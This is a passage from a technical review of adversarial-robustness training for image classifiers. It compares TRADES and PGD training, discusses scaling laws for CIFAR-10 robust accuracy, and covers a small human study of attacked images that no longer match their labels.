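Singh and colleagues use cross-entropy on the attacked images, the objective of plain PGD training, which they call the standard technique. They may have left out TRADES because it needs more compute and memory, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. With two attack steps, TRADES would raise the compute per update from 7 units to 11 and would have to hold activations for twice as many images. Their comparisons change the network, the initialization, the augmentation and the number of steps but not the loss, so they don't show whether TRADES would give a better trade-off on ImageNet.

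AWP might help more on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues saw severe robust overfitting. But Singh and colleagues still gained about two points by going from 50 epochs to 300 with heavy augmentation. They kept the best checkpoint of each run, so accuracy could have fallen later in training, but the gain suggests that augmentation already provides some of AWP's benefit. A direct test would settle whether AWP adds anything further, and it would increase the compute by 43% for a two-step attack.

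A robust ImageNet model can be fine-tuned for other datasets, so the compute spent training it can be useful more than once. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-B on CIFAR-10 and got 93.55% clean accuracy and 58.17% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is two points higher than that of TRADES-AWP on WRN-34-10 and its clean accuracy is eight points higher, but its training used over a million extra labelled photographs.

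### How far more compute would go

Two groups have tried to predict what larger training runs would achieve on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 Wide ResNets with PGD training or TRADES, using one to ten attack steps and, in some runs, a million synthetic images. They fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and got an exponent of 0.01. By this fit, ten times the compute would multiply accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%.

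This forecast proved too pessimistic. Their best model reached 60.14% robust accuracy, and by their scaling law, matching the current CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much compute. Even with an exponent of 0.015, the highest that rounding allows, it would take nearly 800,000 times as much. Their largest runs took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leader with the TRADES loss using over 10²¹, a few dozen times as much.

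The main difference was the supply of synthetic images, and Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that runs with extra data improved faster. Their baseline was also weak. Despite careful checking, they got 59.92% from a published recipe with a reported 63.58%. They ran each setting only once and ruled out ImageNet because a single large CIFAR-10 run took more than 16 days on four V100s.

Bartoldson and colleagues built the amount and quality of the data into their law. For perfect synthetic images, its basic form is

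$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on the test set. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is what remains however large they get. For imperfect images, B and E depend on image quality.

At realistic scales, the law implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images. Earlier leading networks were too large. With the same training compute, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the previous leader, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million. Halving the recommended network size takes only about 10% more training compute, which is worthwhile for a model that will classify many images.

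The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as compute grows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times the compute of their leading model, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs.

I would not put much weight on either number as a forecast.

 

The runs used for the fit span about three orders of magnitude, from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimate for human performance is almost ten orders of magnitude above the largest run. The formula also assumes a minimum loss, because E never shrinks. A simpler fit by the same researchers has no minimum, and at 10²⁵ operations it predicts a loss of 0.50 for one of their image generators, below the minimums of 0.55 and 0.56 from the other two fits. All the fits describe Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10,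 and a vision transformer has since passed the leader with 74.97%.

### Attacked images that people mislabel

The attacked images themselves provide better evidence for a limit below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack succeeded against their leading model. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, the people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

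Some of these images no longer match their labels. The researchers called an attacked image valid if two of the four classifiers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to show the original object clearly.

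This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter an image's true class. The assumption holds better for ordinary networks, whose adversarial perturbations look like noise. An attack that fools a robust network has to change features that people also use. Without the invalid images, the leader's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

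The study is small, and its three participants all belonged to the research team. Their 90.46% is not a human equivalent of robust accuracy, because the attack optimised the images to fool the network rather than people. Roughly three of the missing 9.5 points are not due to the attack, because the participants also misclassified some of the unmodified versions of the 2,629 images. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

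Preliminary tests by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that training attacks can produce invalid images as well. In that case, the robustness term of TRADES trains the network to keep predicting "cat" for an image that now shows a dog. Training with a smaller ε would make such images rarer, but it would also prepare the network less well for the standard test at 8/255.
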